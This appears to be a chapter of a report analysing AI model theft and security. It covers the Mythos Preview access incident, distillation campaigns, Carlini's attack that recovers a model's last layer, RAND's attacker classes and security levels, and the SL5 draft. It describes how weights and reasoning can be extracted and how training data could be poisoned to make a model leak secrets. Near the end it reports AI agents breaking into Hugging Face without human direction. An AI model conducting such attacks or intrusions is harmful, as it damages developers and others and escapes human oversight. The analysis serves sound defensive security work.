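In April 2026 a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Bloomberg reported that they belonged to a private online forum and had got in partly through the access of someone working for an Anthropic contractor. They had apparently been using the model for about two weeks by then. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended to its own systems. Nobody has reported that the group obtained the weights. The details come mainly from a member of the group, so they are less certain than the fact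 that Anthropic investigated.

The access seems to have done little harm, since the group reportedly wanted to try out the model rather than attack anyone. Anthropic could also end the access, which it couldn't have done if the group had taken the file. But an intruder could do harm in two weeks with a model that can find weaknesses in other people's software. With a seed AI, an intruder might use the time to ask it how to build another one.

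### Insiders, partners and hackers compared

| Case | Who got access | What they reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Unknown, after release to researchers | Weights | The leaker posted them |
| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Hacker | Details about GPT-4 | Press report, more than a year later |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Employee | Documents on computing systems | Outside tip after a public talk |
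| Mistral, 2024 | Customer's employee | Compressed weights | The leaker posted them |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Outsiders, through a contractor | Use of the model | Press report |
| OpenAI's code, 2026 | Security researchers | Source code | The researchers reported it |
| Anthropic's messages, 2026 | Security company | Messages, extent disputed | The company announced it |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Unknown hackers | Customer data and unfinished models | Fireworks told its customers |
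| OpenAI's meeting room, 2026 | Employee, allegedly | Possibly conversations | Staff found the recorder |

Partners are probably a smaller danger to a seed AI's weights than these cases suggest. Both confirmed leaks of a developer's weights started with a copy that the developer had deliberately shared, while hackers mostly reached messages and code, and the one convicted insider took documents. But developers share the weights whose loss would harm them least. Meta gave LLaMA to a wide circle of researchers, and Mistral's leaked model was already out of date. A developer would probably be much more careful with a seed AI.

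Partners matter in another way, because a hacker can attack them instead of the developer. The second Fireworks break-in went through a cloud provider, the Mythos Preview users went through a contractor, and Cathedral reportedly went through other companies' products. Even if each partner is fairly safe, the risk adds up. If *n* partners each have an independent chance *r* of letting someone in during a year, the chance that at least one does is

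$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If 20 partners each had an independent 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%. The 2% is invented, but the calculation shows why a developer that wants to protect a seed AI should have as few partners as possible.

The cases also overrepresent people who wanted attention or didn't care about getting caught. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers posted their files for anyone to download, Ding advertised his expertise on stage, and the security companies announced their success. A criminal group might reveal a theft by demanding a ransom, but an intelligence service that wanted to use a stolen model would have good reason to hide the theft.

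This bias probably affects hackers and insiders more than partners' leaks, because a public leak can't be kept secret. The small number of known thefts by hackers is therefore poor evidence that hackers are less dangerous. If three researchers could reach OpenAI's main code repository in July 2026, a well-funded state could probably have done so too, though reaching the weights might have been much harder. Nobody outside the companies and a few intelligence services can say whether a state has tried.

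## Evidence on copying a model without taking its file

A customer who buys access to a model can collect its answers and train another model to imitate it, without breaking into anything. Rivals can also learn the ideas behind the model, or work them out for themselves. Egress limits do little to prevent this, because no large file has to leave the data centre.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The copier collects many questions that cover the skills it wants to copy and has the teacher answer them. It throws out bad answers, such as programs that fail their tests, and trains the student to produce the rest. The student is usually already a capable model, so the copier only has to add skills to it.

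At each step, the teacher gives every possible next token *v* a probability. A developer that distils its own model can use all of these probabilities, and trains the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(v)$$

An outsider usually sees only the token *y* that the teacher picked, and has to use

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log p_{\text{student}}(y)$$

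If the teacher model scores two words equally, the first version shows both and the second shows only one. The two versions average out to the same thing over many answers, so an outsider can recover the missing information by asking more questions.

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is valuable to someone copying the model, because a student model trained on it can learn how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Developers therefore tend to hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

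### What a student learns

One way to measure distillation is to ask how much of the distance to the teacher it covers:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}}{T - S_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *T* is the teacher's score, and the other two terms are the student's scores with and without the teacher's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports such scores for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion, on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The student then solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by trial and reward instead, it solved 47.0%. Distillation therefore closed about 78% of the gap between 47.0% and R1's score.

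That is close to the best case for a copier, because DeepSeek had unlimited access to the teacher and all of its reasoning, and mathematics problems have answers that a computer can check. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports much weaker results from training small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the students closed almost none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the collected answers hardly covered. They had mostly picked up its confident style. Today's students are larger and start with more knowledge, so they should do better, but a copier still has to think of a skill before asking the teacher about it.

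A seed AI's most valuable skill would be running a research programme. Someone copying the model without its file can collect millions of short programs, but far fewer examples of projects that took weeks and succeeded.

The teacher's owner can't switch off a distilled model, just as they can't switch off a stolen one, but a distilled model is worse in most other ways. Stolen weights come with every ability the model has, including those nobody has thought to test. The thief can question the model as often as they like without the owner noticing, and could distil it into a smaller one. A distiller needs a good model to start from, computers to train it on and continued access to the teacher. If the frontrunner kept its seed AI for internal use, outsiders would have nothing to distil, though a thief might still get the weights.

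### The accusations of 2026

In a letter of 10 June 2026 to two members of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack on its models. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The operators concentrated on software engineering, long tasks and the reasoning that AI agents use. In February, Anthropic had reported about 16 million exchanges by three smaller Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

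The Alibaba figures work out to about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A developer that looked at one account at a time might see nothing strange. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the campaign produced about 29 billion tokens, or roughly 115 GB of text. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, that would have cost less than $600,000. The campaign also collected 36 times as many examples as DeepSeek used in its experiment, so the operators had plenty of material if most of the exchanges were useful for training.

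Anthropic linked the campaign to Mythos Preview. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* describes the aim as giving Alibaba's Qwen model access to Mythos Preview's abilities. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, so the operators presumably questioned other versions of Claude. Training on those answers can't directly give Qwen a skill that only Mythos has. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, give a more modest and more plausible version of the claim, that distillation helps China reach Mythos Preview's level sooner.

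On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, they state that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* describes as one of the most advanced Chinese models.

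Some of the advisory's details conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the advisory gives. The mistake doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the list.

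The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure was never the full cost of R1 or V3. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that DeepSeek excluded earlier research and experiments from it, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

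None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had dismissed a White House memo on the same subject in April as "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. The Next Web also notes that the agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than that it directed them.

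Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang of the state newspaper Global Times that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to protect a monopoly. Neither he nor the reporters are neutral, but he is right that companies outside China also distill models. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. Anthropic isn't neutral either, since the same letter asked Congress for penalties and for tighter controls on the chips its Chinese rivals use.

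Attribution is also difficult. Lawfare describes a grey market that sells Chinese users access to American models through intermediaries, using fake identities where necessary. Its customers include students, professors, hobbyists and programmers as well as AI companies. Anthropic can count the exchanges, but some traffic from a suspicious group of accounts might come from people who only wanted help with their work. However, according to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its restrictions. At least some of these accusations are probably right.

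### How much the copiers gained

Anthropic counted exchanges and accounts, and the agencies listed models and estimated volumes, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much the Chinese models improved as a result. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, though this wording leaves open how close the match is.

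Outsiders can measure the teacher's score and the student's score with distillation, but the formula for the share of the gap closed also requires the student's score without distillation. Only the developers of Qwen and Kimi could train versions of those models without Claude's answers. Anthropic could get a rough idea by training an open-weight model on the same 28.8 million answers, which it presumably has in its records. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation and how much from their own research.

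Distillation may also have become cheaper. In October the security company Xint reported a flaw in how OpenAI's systems compact (shorten) long conversations so that a model can continue them. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another (Townsend 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*). This could save a copier money, because reasoning is the part of a model's output that developers try hardest to hide. But a copier would still have to train a rival model on the traces to find out how much they help.

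To counter distillation, the agencies recommend that developers check identities more strictly and watch for accounts that run around the clock. Developers could also make distillation less rewarding by giving suspected copiers less detailed reasoning or quietly sending their questions to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

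The Next Web objects that ordinary customers would get worse answers without knowing why. A hypothetical example shows how many could be affected. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to copiers, and a detector catches 90% of the copiers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag 22,500 copiers and almost 100,000 other customers, so more than four in five of those getting worse answers would be innocent. Looking for groups of accounts that behave alike should produce fewer mistakes, though copiers can make their accounts behave differently from one another.

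### Recovering part of a model exactly

A distilled model imitates the original's behavior but has different weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that an outsider could recover some of a model's actual weights through a public interface. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary. Because *h* is much smaller than *V*, the scores follow a pattern that reveals *h* and, apart from some mathematical ambiguity, the layer itself.

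"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The attack also found the exact hidden dimension, *h*, of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ChatGPT used at the time. The paper estimates that recovering that model's last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to limit what users could learn about the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, which made the attack much more expensive or impossible.

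The result was a surprise because developers had treated even the width of their models as secret. But the last layer is a tiny part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and an *h* of 10,000, it would contain a billion parameters, or 0.1% of a trillion-parameter model. The method depends on that layer being a simple multiplication and doesn't extend to the layers beneath it, so it is no substitute for stealing the file.

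### Why ideas are harder to guard than a file

A rival who copies a model through distillation or Carlini's method learns little about the algorithmic insights the developer used to train it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2.8 times as many processors for the same result.

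Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a country could use stolen insights to offset a shortage of hardware, but this helps only up to a point because the owner keeps the insights too. Suppose the frontrunner has five times the follower's computing power and methods eight months ahead. The better methods double its advantage to tenfold. If the follower stole them, the advantage would fall back to fivefold because the hardware gap would remain.

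Insights also last longer than models. A developer that learned early how to train models on human ratings, the technique that made chatbots pleasant to use, could have applied it to every model it built afterwards.

The most valuable ideas are hard to guard because they are often short and known to many people. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that someone could give away the idea behind the transformer, the basic design of nearly all large language models, in a phone call or a conversation at a party. RAND's earlier report on weights recommends keeping them on servers and off employees' laptops, but ideas can't be confined this way because researchers remember them.

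RAND lists 44 ways to obtain insights, in nine categories, and 38 of them also threaten weights. The other six are elicitation (getting someone to talk), former employees, reading over someone's shoulder, surveillance from inside the building, surveillance from outside it, and poisoning a model's training data so that it reveals secrets. If investigators' suspicions about the recorder in OpenAI's meeting room are correct, it was an example of surveillance from inside the building.

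The experts worried most about people. They judged some methods feasible even for amateurs, such as tricking employees or using exposed passwords, because these depend more on the owner's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A company's own AI tools can also leak secrets. For example, a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might explain a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

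RAND proposes five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each adding to the one before. All five assume that the developer has suitable protection for its weights, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private copies of AI models for internal tests |
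| ISL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Sharing research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Leading state agencies in ordinary operations | Soundproof and radio-shielded rooms, travel rules, no AI coding assistants that run elsewhere |
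| ISL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Isolated sites, vetted staff, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the secrets so that nobody knows all of them. Hanson imagines 20 insights that each double a system's effectiveness. If a developer spread them evenly over ten compartments, a spy in one would learn two insights and gain a factor of four, instead of the factor of a million from all 20. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

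This is a serious drawback, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. A frontrunner that adopted ISL5 might lose some of the lead it was trying to protect. The experts agreed about the basic measures but disagreed about whether the strictest ones were worth the disruption. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered advanced physical security essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money.

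The levels are based on expert opinion. Twenty people took part in RAND's workshop in May 2025, half of them remotely, and rated which attacks were feasible and which defences would help. They didn't test the levels against real attackers. The report also doesn't calculate what the theft of a particular insight would cost its owner.

### How far behind the followers are

An insight loses its value to a thief once someone else discovers or publishes it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

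If these estimates are right, anyone with enough hardware can download a model about as good as the best one of four months ago. A thief who steals the newest model and needs *d* months to get it running gains

$$\text{months gained} = L - d$$

over someone who waits *L* months for an open-weight equivalent. With a lag of four months and one month of preparation, the thief gains three. Nevo's view that a theft could put an attacker years ahead seems much too high for an ordinary commercial model in 2026. Three months would hardly justify a billion-dollar operation by an intelligence service, unless it needed a particular ability, such as hacking, at a particular time.

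But the lag probably understates what a thief could gain. It is measured between released models, and a laboratory may be using a better one internally. If the laboratory holds that model back for three months, a thief who takes it on the first day gains those three months as well. Open-weight models may also do better on standard tests than in real work, particularly if their developers trained them with those tests in mind. And if the companies that publish the best open weights kept their next ones secret, people who rely on downloads could wait longer than the lag suggests.

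Open-weight developers are also not catching up entirely on their own. Several of the companies that publish leading open-weight models are among the six named in the American advisory. If Kimi K3 owes much of its ability to Claude, the lag is short partly because distillation works well, and it could grow if American developers found a way to stop distillation. Without a measurement of what distillation contributed, it is hard to say by how much.

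The same lag of a few months would matter far more during a takeoff. If capability doubled every month, the frontrunner would be 16 times as capable as a follower four months behind.

The lag itself would probably grow too. Suppose the frontrunner takes *t* months to get through a stage of the takeoff, and a follower that starts the stage *L* months later works at a fraction *s* of its speed. By the end of the stage, the lag is

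$$L + t\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right)$$

If a follower starts a stage four months behind and works half as fast as the frontrunner, which finishes the stage in a year, the lag grows to 16 months. The follower might well be slower, because a frontrunner whose AI does most of the research would have less need to hire from rivals, publish papers or sell access to its best model. Followers would then lose most of the sources that keep the lag short today, and stealing the weights or the insights might be their only quick way to catch up.

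## Expert assessments of attackers, laboratories and security measures

If theft were a follower's only quick way to catch up, the outcome of a takeoff could depend on how well the frontrunner guarded its weights. Known thefts provide little evidence about the most capable attackers, so the next best evidence is the judgement of professionals who break into or defend well-guarded systems. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) collected such judgements, and AI companies, regulators and journalists have since used its scales to discuss how secure a laboratory is.

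### How RAND made its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts, or 31 according to the report's conclusion. Eighteen were current or former staff of leading AI companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. The team used the interviews and published cases to list 38 attack vectors, or ways to gain access to a model's weights.

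RAND listed a method if someone had already used it successfully against a real system. It also included methods that most commenting experts considered new but likely to work, and a few that several experts vouched for but could not support with public evidence.

| Category | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using software flaws that the maker hasn't fixed or doesn't know about |
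| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, finding exposed passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Hidden backdoors in security products |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation, flaws in machine-learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that equipment gives off |
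| Physical access | 7 | Break-ins, military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job applicants |

Only the first four categories, which contain 15 methods in total, are ordinary hacking. A company could have excellent computer security and still lose its weights through a bribed employee. RAND warns that extra effort in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another.

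### What each class of attacker could do

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The experts scored how likely each class was to succeed with each attack method, from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). The last two columns count the scores in RAND's table.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Methods with a chance above 60% | Methods with a chance of 20% or less |
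|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | 0 | 28 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Hackers working alone | 2 | 23 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | 13 | 9 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Intelligence agencies in ordinary operations | 18 | 1 |
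| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 29 | 0 |

The average score rises most between OC2 and OC3, from 1.6 to 2.7. Bribery and extortion, for instance, go from 1 to 4. Part of the rise occurs because OC3 includes both criminal gangs and insiders, and RAND scored each method for whichever member of the class would be best at it. The OC3 scores therefore describe an attacker with a gang's hacking skills and an employee's access, a combination few real attackers have.

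States have resources that a gang can't easily buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. The scores for eavesdropping and for having a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about both rise from 2 at OC3 to 4 at OC4. The most capable states in their top-priority operations are also much better at reaching computers with no network connection (from 2 to 4) and at getting their own people hired (from 3 to 5). Nine methods score 1 for all three weaker classes (the report's text says eight), so a company that prepared only for criminals might never think of them.

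Some methods remain difficult even for OC5. Getting through physical hardware security scores 3, and military takeover scores only 2. The scores also depend on whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, so the low score for military takeover doesn't mean that an army couldn't seize a data centre.

The scores can also make theft look easier than it is, because RAND counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A real theft usually needs several steps. If it takes *k* steps, each with a chance *p* of success, and the attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt works is

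$$1-(1-p^k)^n$$

With three steps at 50% each, a single attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time, but ten independent attempts give a 74% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a failed one may alert the defender or teach the attacker something. Still, states have an advantage because they can try many times. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though these would be spread over many targets.

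### How far to trust the scores

Some experts gave numbers while others gave ranges or comments, and RAND set each score at what it calls a "center of mass" of their opinions, which isn't an average in the usual sense. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. In the later rounds, they saw RAND's tentative scores before answering, which may have pulled their answers towards those scores. Nobody can calculate a margin of error for scores produced this way.

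The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about spies, break-ins, suppliers and the abilities of states, the topics that matter most to the owner of a seed AI. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, which may well be true, though outsiders can't check it.

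RAND thinks its estimates could be too low. Skilled attackers often keep a new method secret for years, and a state that has already paid to develop one can reuse it at little extra cost. The estimates could also be too high, because people who defend systems for a living have good reason to take every threat seriously.

The list shows that a company's secrets can be stolen in many ways, because most of the methods have already worked against real organisations, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. The scores also give a plausible order of difficulty. They can't give the probability that someone will steal a particular laboratory's weights, because the experts imagined an average technology company with only basic protection. A leading AI company should be a harder target, though it is also a more tempting one.

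The scores date from 2024, and RAND marked seven of the 38 methods as likely to change very rapidly, including all five that are specific to AI. For example, RAND gave corporate spies a 20–40% chance of success with distillation, which looks low if the American accusations of 2026 are right.

### The five security levels

RAND's five security levels match the attacker classes, so a company at SL3 should be able to stop most attacks by class OC3. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it. RAND assigned each measure to a level by finding the weakest attacker class with more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the method that the measure counters, then adjusted the levels after more talks with the experts.

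SL1 is mostly what a company gets by using modern software and a good cloud provider. It restricts who can open sensitive files, keeps a record of who did, requires more than a password to log in, and installs updates fairly promptly. RAND says this stops only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2 the company keeps weights only on servers, never on employees' laptops, and encrypts them whenever it moves them. It also tracks every copy on its network so that none is left unprotected, and it pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

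SL3 is designed for an attacker who already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. The company moves its weights to a few dedicated machines, gives fewer people access and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. It also hardens the interfaces, the programs through which staff use the model, so that an engineer can question the model or run a training job without being able to read out the weights. This works because few jobs require free access to the weights.

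SL3 also adds an insider-threat programme that monitors for unusual behaviour, and decoys that trigger an alarm when someone accesses them. The supply chain, which RAND takes to include air conditioners, has to be about as secure as the company itself.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Hardened interfaces would make it easier to limit access, because staff who can work through an interface don't need direct access.

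At SL4 the company relies on specially designed hardware instead of software to protect the most important points. For example, it builds an egress limit into the hardware. It also protects weights during use with confidential computing, which keeps them encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, so an attacker who controls the rest of the server can't read them. The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use with large models. SL4 companies also vet their investors, ban personal devices near the weights and occasionally test their employees' honesty.

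SL5 requires keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, except when customers need to use the model. Not even the most senior staff may enter the room alone, and the company must make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. RAND is more cautious about this level than about the others, writing that someone could "plausibly" claim it would stop most top-priority state operations. RAND also wrote that no one could achieve SL5 at the time.

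The number of independent layers of protection rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all the layers would be 9% at SL3, 0.8% at SL4 and less than 0.01% at SL5. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If an administrator has keys to several layers, or all the layers use a chip with the same flaw, eight layers could give little more protection than one.

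Experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about hardware limits on output, which some called incredibly useful and others called ineffective and harmful to normal work. The calculations for these egress limits suggest that both views are partly right, since a limit works well for a model that only its developer uses and poorly for a popular public one.

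### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into requirements that a company could build to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a preliminary draft. Its main example of a company that would need SL5 is one approaching fully automated AI research, which is very close to having a seed AI. Such a company would earn more from using its model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to disconnect the model from the internet.

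The design puts one isolated network inside another. The outer network handles development, training and internal use, and has no outside connections. It contains weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and every machine that needs direct access to them. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility. A physical cap limits how much data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers require encrypted drives.

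Every program must pass tests and receive a digital signature before it can run inside an enclave. That would make automated research almost impossible, so the standard separates the model from its experiments. The model runs inside the enclave and sends out the code for an experiment, which then runs in a confined environment on the outer network without a full human review.

The standard is also demanding for chip makers. Processors in an enclave have to prevent the computer they are attached to from reading their memory, encrypt the data they send to each other and run only signed code. Nvidia's Blackwell processors rely on the computer's main chip for part of this protection, and manufacturers don't claim that their commercial designs withstand physical attacks. Since designing a chip takes years, AI companies have to ask for these features long before they need them.

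The buildings would resemble the rooms in which American agencies handle their most sensitive secrets, with no wireless devices and, where safety rules allow, no windows. Shielded racks around the servers would weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power. Staff would fall into five sensitivity levels, with stricter background checks at each higher level. Only those at the highest level could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present.

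Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, for contributing to the draft, but note that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Their involvement makes it more likely that the requirements take some account of how laboratories work. But the draft lists requirements rather than describing a facility that somebody has built and tested, and Thiergart and colleagues openly acknowledge the gaps.

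One gap is training across several sites. Computers that train a model together normally exchange data many times a minute, but the standard would require enclaves in different buildings to exchange it on drives. The draft offers the speculative example that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day. If they can't, a frontrunner would have to fit its largest training runs into one facility or accept a weaker rule.

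An attacker could also plant text or code on the public web that corrupts a model trained on it, perhaps so that the model later leaks secrets. The standard requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it, but nobody has a screening method that works reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

Even with signed code, an attacker might combine several harmless, approved operations into one that leaks data, and current processors don't prevent this. The draft also lets each company set its own cap on outgoing data and have its own security chief approve its buildings. A chief under pressure to start a training run might be less strict.

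RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an SL5 facility used only to run models that are already trained. It relies partly on data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction, and on mathematical proofs that critical parts behave as designed. This design limits connectivity and keeps the software fixed. Those limits might suit a finished model, but a seed AI that keeps changing its own design would need a facility that could adapt to those changes.

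### The cost in research speed

RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would damage productivity and collaboration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict even more with productivity and collaboration when the aim is to protect ideas, because that restricts how people talk and travel as well as what they do with one file. Neither report measures how much strict security would slow research down.

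A simple calculation shows when it might be worth the cost. Suppose that strict security slows the frontrunner's research by a fraction *f* and lowers the chance of a theft during the year by *r*, and that a theft would wipe out a lead of *L* months. Security then protects more of the lead than it uses up if

$$r \times L > 12 \times f$$

If strict security slowed research by 20% and lowered the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, it would be worthwhile only if the company's lead exceeded eight months. An ordinary commercial lead of about four months wouldn't justify it, but the 16-month lead that could develop during a takeoff would. The inputs are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which a government would care about even if the company's lead were short.

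This helps explain why companies put off the strictest measures, and why doing so is risky. By the time a lead is long enough to justify SL5, it will be too late to start designing chips and buildings for it. The task force therefore wants laboratories to prepare now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Even six months may be slow, because in Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff, the frontrunner reaches crossover after nine months, and a switch begun on the first day would take up two-thirds of that time. OpenAI also expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, which could be before any laboratory is ready for SL5.

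### Help from the state

RAND and the task force both expect that a company would probably need government help to reach SL5. Background checks are the clearest example. A company can interview an applicant's friends and search public records, but it can't check an intelligence agency's files for meetings with foreign spies. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new laws. Governments could also provide better encryption equipment and access to trusted chip factories.

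State help also carries risks, because officials who vet a company's staff and supply its equipment would gain influence over the company and perhaps a way into its systems. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign government acting in secret, but warns that a company will find its weights much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. Those services could be strongly tempted to target a company that has a seed AI.

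### Where the laboratories stand

According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had not had access to its systems, which suggests that the ratings were made from outside the companies.

The objection is fair, because outsiders can't see many of the measures that separate SL3 from SL2, such as how many people can access the weights and how well the interfaces resist copying. A single number is also an inexact summary of a company's security. RAND says the levels aren't a complete standard, and a company might have hardware limits from SL4 while still lacking something from SL2. But an outsider could also rate a company too highly, since outsiders can't see its weaknesses either.

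Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 security standard, adopted in May 2025, at criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excluded states that specifically target the company and highly sophisticated insiders. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards don't cover everything. The reported rating is therefore roughly what one would expect from the company's own aims.

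The 2026 break-ins also fit a rating of around SL3, but they are weak evidence because none is known to have reached either laboratory's weights.

SL3 wouldn't protect a seed AI, though it would be respectable for most companies. By RAND's definition, it leaves a company exposed to operations that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers, and the task force would require SL5. If the Financial Times' sources are right, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to improve by at least one level, and possibly two or more, before they had such a model.

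### AI as attacker and defender

RAND defined its attacker classes by the number of people involved, which makes less sense when AI systems can do some of the work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them, and the researchers who reached OpenAI's code used one of Anthropic's models. Both cases suggest that a small group can now attempt attacks that used to require a larger one.

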